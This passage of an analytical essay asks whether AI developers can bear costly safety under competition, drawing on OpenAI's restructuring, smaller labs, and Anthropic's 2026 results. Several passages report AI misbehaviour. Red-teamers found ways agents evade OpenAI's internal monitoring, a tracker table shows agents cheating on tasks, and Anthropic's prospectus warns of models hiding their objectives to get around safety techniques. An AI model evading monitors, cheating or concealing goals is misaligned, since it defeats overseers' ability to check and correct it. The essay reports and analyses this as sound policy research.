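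The foundation also kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a new product, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The directors must put the charitable mission ahead of shareholders' interests when they decide on safety and security. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a group of critics, calls this part of a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original plan, though still contrary to its mission. A special class of share would let the foundation keep control of the board even if it sold its whole stake, according to Bracy's *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026).

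Selling its shares might even make the foundation a better guardian, because it would no longer have a financial reason to let a risky release go ahead. While it holds the shares, a safety delay that cut the company's value by 10% would lose the foundation $13 billion that it could have given to charity.

Who holds these powers matters more than what they are. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, only two of the foundation's 11 directors sat outside the company's board in October 2026. One was Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September, about six weeks before a deadline that OpenAI had agreed with California. As foundation directors, the other nine would have to overrule decisions they had helped make for the company. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no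 evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The board arguably tried to do so when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned within days.

### Competition for capital or leaders' choices?

OpenAI needed a for-profit business because it had to compete for capital. Fortune (2025) reported that, in the 2025 restructuring, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft. That is nearly twice the value of the foundation's stake, and donors seem very unlikely to give that much.

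The need for capital also helps explain why the cap disappeared. Suppose an early investor saw a 1% chance of a thousandfold return. That chance would be worth $10 per dollar invested without a cap, but only $1 if returns were capped at 100 times the investment. A rival that offered uncapped shares could therefore raise the same money on much better terms.

OpenAI's need for money doesn't determine how much control its nonprofit should keep. *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) reports that OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, then changed its plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California. OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control and still completed its deal with Microsoft. By June 2026 it had filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing, AP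 (2026) reported. Investors evidently did not insist on the original plan, so OpenAI's leaders had more choice than the need for money would suggest. Anthropic, which raises money from many of the same companies, gives a trust the power to elect most of its board.

However, investors may have accepted the foundation's control because they expected it never to interfere. If so, OpenAI's success in raising money shows only that investors will tolerate weak control. If the foundation stopped a popular release, the next round of funding might be much more expensive.

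According to KTLA, Altman's dismissal and return set off the restructuring. That makes the two explanations harder to separate, because executives had a personal reason to weaken a board that had just fired one of them, and investors, who had seen the company nearly lose most of its staff, had a financial reason.

Nonprofits therefore act most like for-profits when money is at stake for both. Nonprofit hospitals pursued new payments and raised prices much as for-profits did, and OpenAI took on investors when it needed computing power. Nonprofits act only partly like for-profits in work that loses money, which includes costly safety. For example, nonprofit hospitals provide more emergency psychiatric care than for-profits do, but they cut back under pressure.

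Legal form alone predicts little about how an organization will behave. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) quotes nearly identical promises to benefit humanity from three developers with different structures: Google DeepMind, which is part of an ordinary listed company; OpenAI, which answers to a foundation; and Anthropic, which has a trust. It probably matters more who chooses the managers, and whether anyone outside the business can overrule them and has ever done so, since the hospitals described above kept their nonprofit status while a for-profit company ran them.

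## Can a careful developer survive and still lose its influence?

A careful developer can lose most of its market share and still make a profit and follow its safety policy. But if its purpose was to shape how people build the most powerful AI models, its survival is weak evidence of success, because other companies may be building those models and ignoring it.

Suppose a developer sells carefully tested models to hospitals for $500 million a year, but its best model is two years behind everybody else's. Its work makes patients safer, which may be all its owners wanted. But if the main danger is that people lose control of a model more capable than any before it, the developer's strict rules for handling such a model may come too late to matter, because another developer will have built one two years earlier.

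### Measuring influence

Influence is harder to measure than solvency, and each of the obvious measures leaves out something important:

| Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Time behind the best model | Models that developers keep to themselves |
| Share of the computing power used at the frontier | New ideas, and how much of the computing power only serves customers |
| Safety practices that rivals copy | Whether rivals follow them, and whether they would have adopted them anyway |
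| Weight in lawmaking | Whether the developer uses it to make laws stricter or weaker |

Time behind the leader is the easiest to estimate. At the recent pace of progress on Epoch AI's index, a developer whose best model is seven points below the record is about six months behind. But a developer that keeps up by distilling the leader's models may be close behind without deciding anything about how the leader builds them.

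A developer with a small share of computing power can still have a large influence. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, pointed out that no experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer used more than 64 of that year's chips. The transformer is the design behind today's language models.

A developer can lose its influence on lawmaking quickly. In July 2023, the start-up Inflection was one of seven companies that made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Eight months later, it had lost most of its staff. A developer can also influence lawmaking without the best models. In November 2023, Germany, France and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act, after the German developer Aleph Alpha and the French developer Mistral had lobbied for lighter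 rules.

### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. On its website, SSI promises to work on "one goal and one product," a safe AI that far surpasses people, and describes its safety work as "insulated from short-term commercial pressures." Investors valued the company at $30 billion in March 2025, when it had about 20 employees.

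A company without revenue has no customers for a cheaper rival to take, so only its investors can penalize it for spending on safety. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever* jokes that SSI is safer without a product, because once it has one, people will judge it by that product and its revenue.

A company this small also needs little money to survive. SSI had raised $3 billion by the time of the interview. If it employed 50 people at the average cost of an Anthropic employee, its payroll would be about $64 million a year, and $3 billion would cover that for more than 45 years.

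Computing power costs far more. Sutskever argued that much of his rivals' money goes to serving customers and adding product features, and that a company trying a different approach doesn't need the largest computer to prove the approach works. Patel then cited estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, not counting the cost of serving customers. Sutskever replied that his rivals spread their computing power over many more projects, but he accepted that much more computing power helps in building the very best system.

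In July 2026, SSI announced an investment from Nvidia that it said would increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). By late August it had raised $7 billion (Globes, 2026, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*). If SSI spent all of that in one year, it would be spending about a tenth of what Anthropic owes for the year that began in October under contracts that are mostly for computing power. The gap in computing power for research is probably smaller, since Anthropic uses much of its computing power to serve customers.

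SSI's insulation from the market may not last. When Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence without selling anything first, Sutskever answered "Maybe." He liked being able to avoid the "rat race," but he had come to think that people need to see powerful AI at work before they can understand it. So he believed that a developer loses some influence by staying out of the market. In August, Globes reported that some investors were thought to be pressing for progress toward a product, and that one of them expected SSI's first model within days. SSI doesn't appear to have released it by early December.

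Safety spending probably has little to do with SSI's lack of influence so far. SSI doesn't publish what it spends on safety, and it plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. Its rivals can't copy its practices because it has revealed so little about them. SSI could gain influence quickly if its research succeeds.

### Inflection, Aleph Alpha and Cohere

Inflection raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 and released a model in March 2024 that it said came close to GPT-4. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection survived and turned to selling software to businesses. It had been running a free chatbot with few ways to earn back the cost of its chips, which is enough to explain its decline without blaming safety spending. One founder,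 Mustafa Suleyman, now runs Microsoft's AI division and probably has more influence than he did at Inflection, so people can keep their influence when they leave a company.

Aleph Alpha announced more than $500 million in funding in November 2023, much less than the leading American developers had. The next year it moved away from competing to build the largest language models and toward software that helps companies and governments use AI. In September 2026 it agreed to merge with Cohere, a Canadian developer, in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). The merged company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Soltys, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*).

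Cohere isn't failing. The German retailer Schwarz Group had planned to provide €500 million, and a consortium backed by Canada's government was considering another $3 billion, according to ServerNews' *Cohere и Aleph Alpha договорились о слиянии* (2026). By late October, Schwarz was investing billions, and Cohere was pursuing business customers rather than the mass market, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert Milliarden in KI-Start-up Cohere* (2026).

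In announcing the merger, Cohere (2026) advertised "sovereign AI" and governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty, which roughly means that customers and governments keep control of the AI they rely on. Buyers who worry about depending on American companies will pay for this control even if the models aren't the best. Because the safeguards help Cohere sell its products, they aren't costly safety. They also do little to change how OpenAI or Google trains its next model. Cohere may still have considerable influence with the governments of Canada and Germany.

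Money, computing power and the choice of customers explain these three outcomes well enough. The cases show that a developer can survive away from the frontier, but they provide almost no evidence that safety spending pushes developers there.

### Anthropic's argument for staying at the frontier

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that a developer has to work with the most capable models to do the most useful safety research. Some of the most serious problems may appear only in models close to human ability. Methods such as debate, in which models argue with one another to help a person judge their answers, don't work on small models. Researchers also need to see how safety methods change as models grow, and they would need large models to produce convincing evidence that large models are dangerous. A company that builds such models also learns to put new safety research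 into practice quickly.

Anthropic acknowledged that this creates a difficult trade-off, because research motivated by safety could speed up the release of dangerous technology, while too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying models far behind the frontier. It said it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and released it only after its lead over publicly available models had shrunk.

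One objection is that a developer can stay at the frontier only by moving as fast as the companies it wanted to slow down. Andy Matuschak, a researcher who published notes on the statement, complained that it ignored the strong incentives to speed up that founders, funders and employees would have. He also asked why other labs would take notice of Anthropic's safety work. Gan's model strengthens the objection, because each developer in it puts 11% of its computing power into making models more capable when there are two developers, and 50% when there are three. A careful company that joins two others would have to do a lot of good to make up for that increase.

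Anthropic replied in 2023 that it expected rapid progress whether or not it wanted that, and had to prepare for it. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Claude Fable 5.2 within eight days, which gives this view some support. If Anthropic had held its model back, the public would have waited about a week for one as good.

This calculation assumes that OpenAI would have released its model on the same date if it had not been competing with Anthropic, which is doubtful. Every frontier developer can also use the same reasoning to excuse its own speed. In 2022 Anthropic avoided pushing the public frontier forward, but it no longer does.

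The research argument has also weakened since 2023. Outside researchers can now study open-weight models that are only some months behind the best, so they no longer need to train a large model to learn how large models behave. The argument is still strong for dangers that appear first in models that developers keep to themselves.

### Influence without a frontier model

Outside evaluators can sometimes study even those models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and doesn't sell one itself, published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* in October 2026. The report is based on three weeks of tests by two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, who had deep access to OpenAI's system for monitoring the AI agents it uses internally. They found several ways an agent could evade it. When the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement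 learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. It now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI may have planned this change anyway, but two outsiders seem to have had more effect on safety at a leading developer than most smaller developers ever will. The same month, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR tentatively agreed, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

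Evaluators depend on developers for access. A developer that dislikes a report can refuse the next evaluation, and METR can't make anyone follow its advice.

Researchers can influence leading developers by publishing methods, without being invited to. In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced direct preference optimization, a simpler way to train a model on people's choices between pairs of answers. They tested it on models with at most about six billion parameters, far smaller than the best of the time, and Meta used it to train Llama 3 the next year. But this method spread because it made training easier. A method that only adds costs lacks that advantage, so researchers who want rivals to copy it have to keep the added cost low. Developers that would refuse a classifier that adds 23.7% to computing costs might accept one that adds 1%.

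Safety frameworks spread through both routes. METR, then called ARC Evals, helped Anthropic prepare the first Responsible Scaling Policy, which appeared in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so the following May. METR contributed ideas, and Anthropic showed that a company near the frontier could adopt them and keep competing, but it is hard to say which mattered more.

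### A year behind with strict practices, or at the frontier with partial ones

Suppose there is room for three developers at the frontier, and each has a 3% chance of causing a disaster in a given year if it takes no precautions. Strict safety practices remove 80% of that risk, and partial ones remove 40%. A developer whose models are a year behind the frontier has a fifth of the frontier risk before any precautions.

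A careful developer at the frontier with partial practices has a risk of 1.8%. If it accepts a one-year lag to keep strict practices, its own risk falls to 0.12%. What matters more is what happens to everybody else. The table adds up the risks from all the developers:

| If rivals copy | And the careful developer's frontier place would otherwise be | Total risk with it at the frontier | Total risk with it a year behind |
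|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Filled by a careless developer | 7.8% | 9.1% |
| Nothing | Empty | 7.8% | 6.1% |
| Half of a frontier developer's practices, a quarter of a lagging one's | Filled by a careless developer | 6.6% | 7.3% |
| Half of either's practices | Filled by a careless developer | 6.6% | 5.5% |

Staying at the frontier makes sense in the first row because it keeps a careless company out. In the second row, the careful developer does more good by leaving, since one fewer developer is then taking risks at the frontier. Investors have funded new contenders so readily that another company would probably take its place, though perhaps not for some years.

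The lagging developer could also help by showing lawmakers that strict practices are affordable. If a law then required every developer to follow them, the total risk in the first row would fall from 9.1% to 1.9%. Raising the chance of such a law by about 18 percentage points would be enough to match the developer at the frontier, if that developer had no effect on the law. But lawmakers might reasonably doubt that rules that work for year-old models would work for the newest ones.

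The lagging developer also has to pay for its strict practices while its models are worse than open-weight ones that anyone can download. It would need customers who choose it for something other than model quality, as Cohere's do.

The danger for the developer at the frontier is instead that competition gradually weakens its safety practices. In the third row, its advantage disappears if those practices come to remove only 28% of the risk instead of 40%. A decline of that size seems quite possible, since Anthropic gave up its promise to pause before keeping it had become expensive.

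## What does the success of safety-branded developers show?

If markets punish costly safety, a developer known for it should fall behind. Anthropic is the most prominent test. Anthropic (2026) advertises "products that put safety at the frontier," and its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's legal form as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. Yet Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter of 2026.

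### Anthropic's results in 2026

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times as much as a year earlier. In October, it had given investors a figure of $16.8 billion for the quarter; its revenue for all of 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*).

Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which scales recent revenue up to a full year, reached about $81 billion on October 31. According to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026), the company multiplies its usage fees for the last 28 days by 13 and its monthly subscription fees by 12, so one strong month can raise the figure a lot. Ehsan calculates that it was about $71 billion a month earlier.

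Whether Anthropic made a profit in the third quarter depends on the measure. It had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Rijo reports that the company mainly blamed its short-term computing contracts and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charges, it would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Excluding pay in shares as well, the profit was about $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes Anthropic had sold to investors.

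Growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, points out that this was the first quarter in which Anthropic added fewer dollars of revenue than in the quarter before (about $5.4 billion, after $6.8 billion). OpenAI's growth sped up over the same period, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*:

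| | Anthropic, second quarter | Anthropic, third quarter | OpenAI, second quarter | OpenAI, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion | $6.7 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 144% | 47% | 18% | Almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% | −150% | −109% |

Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue and the cloud company's cut as a marketing cost. OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales made through partners, and it has complained that Anthropic's method inflates revenue by billions. Anthropic replies that accounting rules require its method because it is the main seller.

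In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's revenue came through Amazon and Google, which kept about 16 cents of each dollar of those sales, according to 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. If those proportions still held in the third quarter of 2026, a rough correction for the cloud companies' cut would lower Anthropic's revenue to about $15.7 billion, still well ahead of OpenAI's. Anthropic's figure would fall below OpenAI's, to about $9 billion, only if we left out every sale made through the two clouds, which would be unfair because Anthropic keeps most of that money.

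But Anthropic's lead was shrinking by the end of the quarter. OpenAI finished September with run-rate revenue of roughly $50 billion, about 25% above its average for the quarter, while Anthropic's $71 billion was only about 5% above its average. Anthropic then grew by 14% in October, a pace that would amount to about 48% over three months if it continued. Anthropic has warned that growth will slow, possibly sharply.

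### The case that safety pays

Companies increasingly let AI agents edit their software and handle their records. A model that deceives its user or ignores instructions could do a lot of damage, and companies can't easily check for this before they buy. They may therefore treat a developer's reputation for safety as a sign of reliability, much as some families seem to treat a nursing home's nonprofit status as a sign of good care.

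Anthropic's customers would have reason to care about safety. More than 11,900 of them spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier, and around 250 spent more than $10 million. A business that spends $10 million on AI agents has a lot to lose if the agents misbehave.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, goes further. His *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026) argues that the pressure to release new models has also given developers a strong reason to build better tools for making models behave as intended. The main example is Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through long, realistic conversations and tries to draw out deception, sabotage, flattery and other bad behavior. A second model then scores the result. Jan Leike, who now leads Anthropic's alignment work, has said that this gave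 researchers, for the first time, a measure they could steadily improve on. Misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025 at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, even as their models became more capable.

Rinehart draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that nobody knows in advance what will make society safer, so people have to find out by trying things and correcting mistakes. Each correction makes the next one easier. A developer that stops because the next step might be dangerous gives up the knowledge it would need to manage that danger.

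This is a good argument about misbehavior that developers can find and fix. But buyers reward most of that work, so it isn't costly safety. The argument is much weaker for a catastrophe, because nobody can learn from a mistake they can't survive or undo.

The evidence from 2025 doesn't show that competition caused the improvement, either. Elon Musk's xAI faced the same competition, and Rinehart calls its record "a different story altogether." Falling scores may also overstate the progress. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that this may make it less able to measure their alignment (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Rinehart accepts that the trend may not continue as models become much more capable.

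Insurance could give developers another reason to prevent disasters, since careful companies should pay lower premiums. But Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, and lower premiums can't fully reward a developer for preventing losses that insurers would never pay for.

### Other reasons for Anthropic's growth

At the end of 2025, Anthropic was already known for safety, but it was smaller than OpenAI and had made an operating loss of more than $8 billion that year. Anyone who ran the test then would have concluded that the market was punishing safety. Anthropic's safety brand hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, so it can't by itself explain why the company overtook OpenAI, although customers may have started to care more about safety as they gave models more independence.

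Axios credits Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. Coding is probably a large part of this. In November, Amazon and Artificial Analysis both compared new models with Anthropic's on coding, which suggests that Anthropic still set the standard. Existing customers also seem to account for much of the growth. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means roughly that these customers were spending nine times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic's reputation may have helped attract them, but more capable agents, not reputation, explain why they suddenly needed so much more of its product.

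OpenAI's recovery supports this explanation. Its revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter, while its revenue from consumers grew by 20%, according to 孙's *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (2026). Businesses now bring in about half of its revenue, so revenue from them grew from roughly $2.5 billion to $5 billion in three months. 东方财富网's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, credited coding, cybersecurity products and agents for businesses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) also cites "aggressive price cuts". None of the three reports mentions a change in OpenAI's reputation for safety.

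Anthropic's own slowdown also seems to have come from quality and price. Mowshowitz writes that people disliked three of its Opus models in a row, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices on new versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Some customers may be willing to pay extra for a careful developer's models, but Anthropic evidently couldn't rely on that to keep its prices up.

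Market-wide growth explains less of the rise in Anthropic's revenue. OpenAI's revenue was 2.6 to 3 times its level a year earlier. If Anthropic had grown at that rate, its third-quarter revenue would have been roughly $4 billion instead of $17 billion.

The ratio of Anthropic's revenue to OpenAI's rose more than fourfold in a year, a gain so large that it could easily hide a penalty for safety. In the replicator equation, a 5% cost gap lowers that ratio by only 22% a year, even when growth responds strongly to margin (*a* equal to 5). Anthropic could have been under that penalty all year and still overtaken OpenAI, because its coding models or its choice of customers had a much larger effect.

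One company is also too small a sample. Anthropic's success is part of the reason people discuss it as a test of whether safety is good for business. Safe Superintelligence makes even stronger promises about safety and has no comparable sales, but this isn't evidence that safety is bad for business, since the company has chosen not to sell anything yet. The same caution should apply to treating Anthropic's success as evidence that safety helps.

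### Does the brand match the conduct?

Customers who buy from Anthropic because of its reputation may not get the best-behaved model. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
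| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about five times as often as OpenAI's model. It still cheated much less often than most of the other models in the table, so Anthropic's reputation has some basis. But Google's two models differ from each other far more than Anthropic's does from OpenAI's, so a developer's name is a poor guide to how a particular model behaves.

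The tracker measures only one kind of safety, and customers want that kind because an agent that cheats hasn't done the work they paid for. A developer could have the lowest score in the table and still do nothing to protect outsiders from a catastrophe.

METR's October 2026 review credited the low risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models mainly to their limited abilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. METR wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

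If METR is right, Anthropic's models have been fairly safe mostly for reasons that cost Anthropic nothing. The company would need stronger safeguards as its models became more capable, so its largest safety costs may still be ahead. Its sales so far aren't evidence of how the market would respond if it took on those costs.

METR's review doesn't show that Anthropic is less careful than its rivals. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic's evidence, and a similar review of a more secretive company might have much worse findings.

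### How much costly safety does Anthropic bear?

A company's success is evidence that the market tolerates costly safety only if the company does a lot of costly safety work. Anthropic doesn't publish how much it spends on safety or how much of that spending customers don't reward. If the unrewarded spending was 5% of revenue, it came to about $850 million in the third quarter, but if it was 0.5%, it came to about $85 million and would have put Anthropic at very little competitive disadvantage.

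The donation program gives some idea of what Anthropic can afford. The $2.0 billion charge was about 12% of the quarter's revenue, more than twice the 5% cost gap, and matching employees' gifts isn't why customers buy Claude. A company that can take such a charge weeks before selling shares to the public could probably bear a large safety budget too. However, the charge used no cash, and the program may help Anthropic recruit staff. The program shows that Anthropic can pay for something the market doesn't demand, but not that it spends similar sums on safety.

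Anthropic has also dropped its promise to pause and, on Mowshowitz's reading, will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Its growth is weaker evidence that careful developers can thrive because these limits on its commitments exclude some of the most expensive precautions a developer might take.

### What Anthropic's stance has cost it

The clearest loss Anthropic has accepted comes from a dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to allow every lawful use of its models, which would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk."

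Anthropic sued, and in August a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment rights. In September, a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Nolan, the prospectus warns of "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and says customers may delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

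Anthropic's refusal was costly, since it could have kept a large customer by dropping its restrictions. Any rival willing to accept the government's terms can compete for the contracts it lost. But the loss was small next to Anthropic's other sales, which more than doubled in the quarter after the order. Some customers may even have liked the refusal. The episode is good evidence that a fast-growing company can afford to offend one very large buyer, but much weaker evidence about a company that depends on the government for most of its revenue.

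Anthropic also expects its statements on AI policy to cause it trouble. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company fears investigations, selective enforcement of rules, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. It says it could face enforcement that similar rivals escape, which would widen the gap between its costs and theirs. It still expects to keep speaking out on AI policy.

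These political costs come from Anthropic's involvement in politics, not from its safety work. They aren't a result of market selection either, because they can arise without any competitor undercutting Anthropic. A developer that tested its models just as carefully but stayed out of politics might avoid most of them, and one that campaigned loudly but cut its testing might still face them. They reduce profit like any other cost, so if they last, investors and managers will have a reason to want the company to be less outspoken.

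### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Customers might buy Anthropic's models because of its safety work, or for other reasons. The two explanations predict different things:

| Event | If customers pay for safety | If they buy for other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| A rival releases a slightly better model | Most customers stay | Many move some of their work |
| Anthropic delays a model for more safety tests | Sales suffer less than after an ordinary delay | Sales suffer as much as after any delay |
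| Outside evaluators criticize its safeguards | Sales fall | Sales hardly change |
| Buyers can pay extra for stronger safeguards | Many do | Few do |

We already have a little evidence on the first and third. Anthropic's growth slowed when OpenAI's models improved, as we would expect if customers care mainly about quality, though its revenue still rose. METR published its critical review on October 20, and Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose 14% that month. This is weak evidence, because most customers had probably not read the review by the end of October.

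A delay would be more informative, especially if somebody else chose the date. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it didn't let them return until July 1, as Lawfare reported in October. Weekly sales before, during and after those 19 days would show how many customers left and how many came back, which would give a good estimate of what a short delay costs. They wouldn't show whether customers reward a company for choosing to be careful, and a comparison with OpenAI would be imperfect because the government also persuaded OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6.

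Willingness to pay is easier to measure directly. A researcher could offer several hundred business buyers the same model on two contracts, one of which adds an outside audit of its safeguards, and vary the price difference at random. If buyers would pay an average of 3% more for the audited version, a developer that spends 5% of its revenue on those safeguards would have a cost gap of only about 2%. The audit should cover a danger to outsiders, such as help with biological weapons. Otherwise buyers might pay for it to protect themselves, and the result would be weak evidence about costly safety. Real contracts would also be better than a survey, since survey respondents can say they care about safety without paying for it.

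Anthropic may soon provide a harder test. It says in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* that the company is considering whether to require human review and approval of some research tasks that its models now carry out automatically. Such a rule would slow the research that Anthropic considers essential to keeping up with its rivals, and customers would see no direct benefit. If Anthropic adopted the rule and its competitors didn't, its models might fall behind within months. But a single bad release could cause the same decline, so researchers would need to see similar rules at several developers before blaming the rule.
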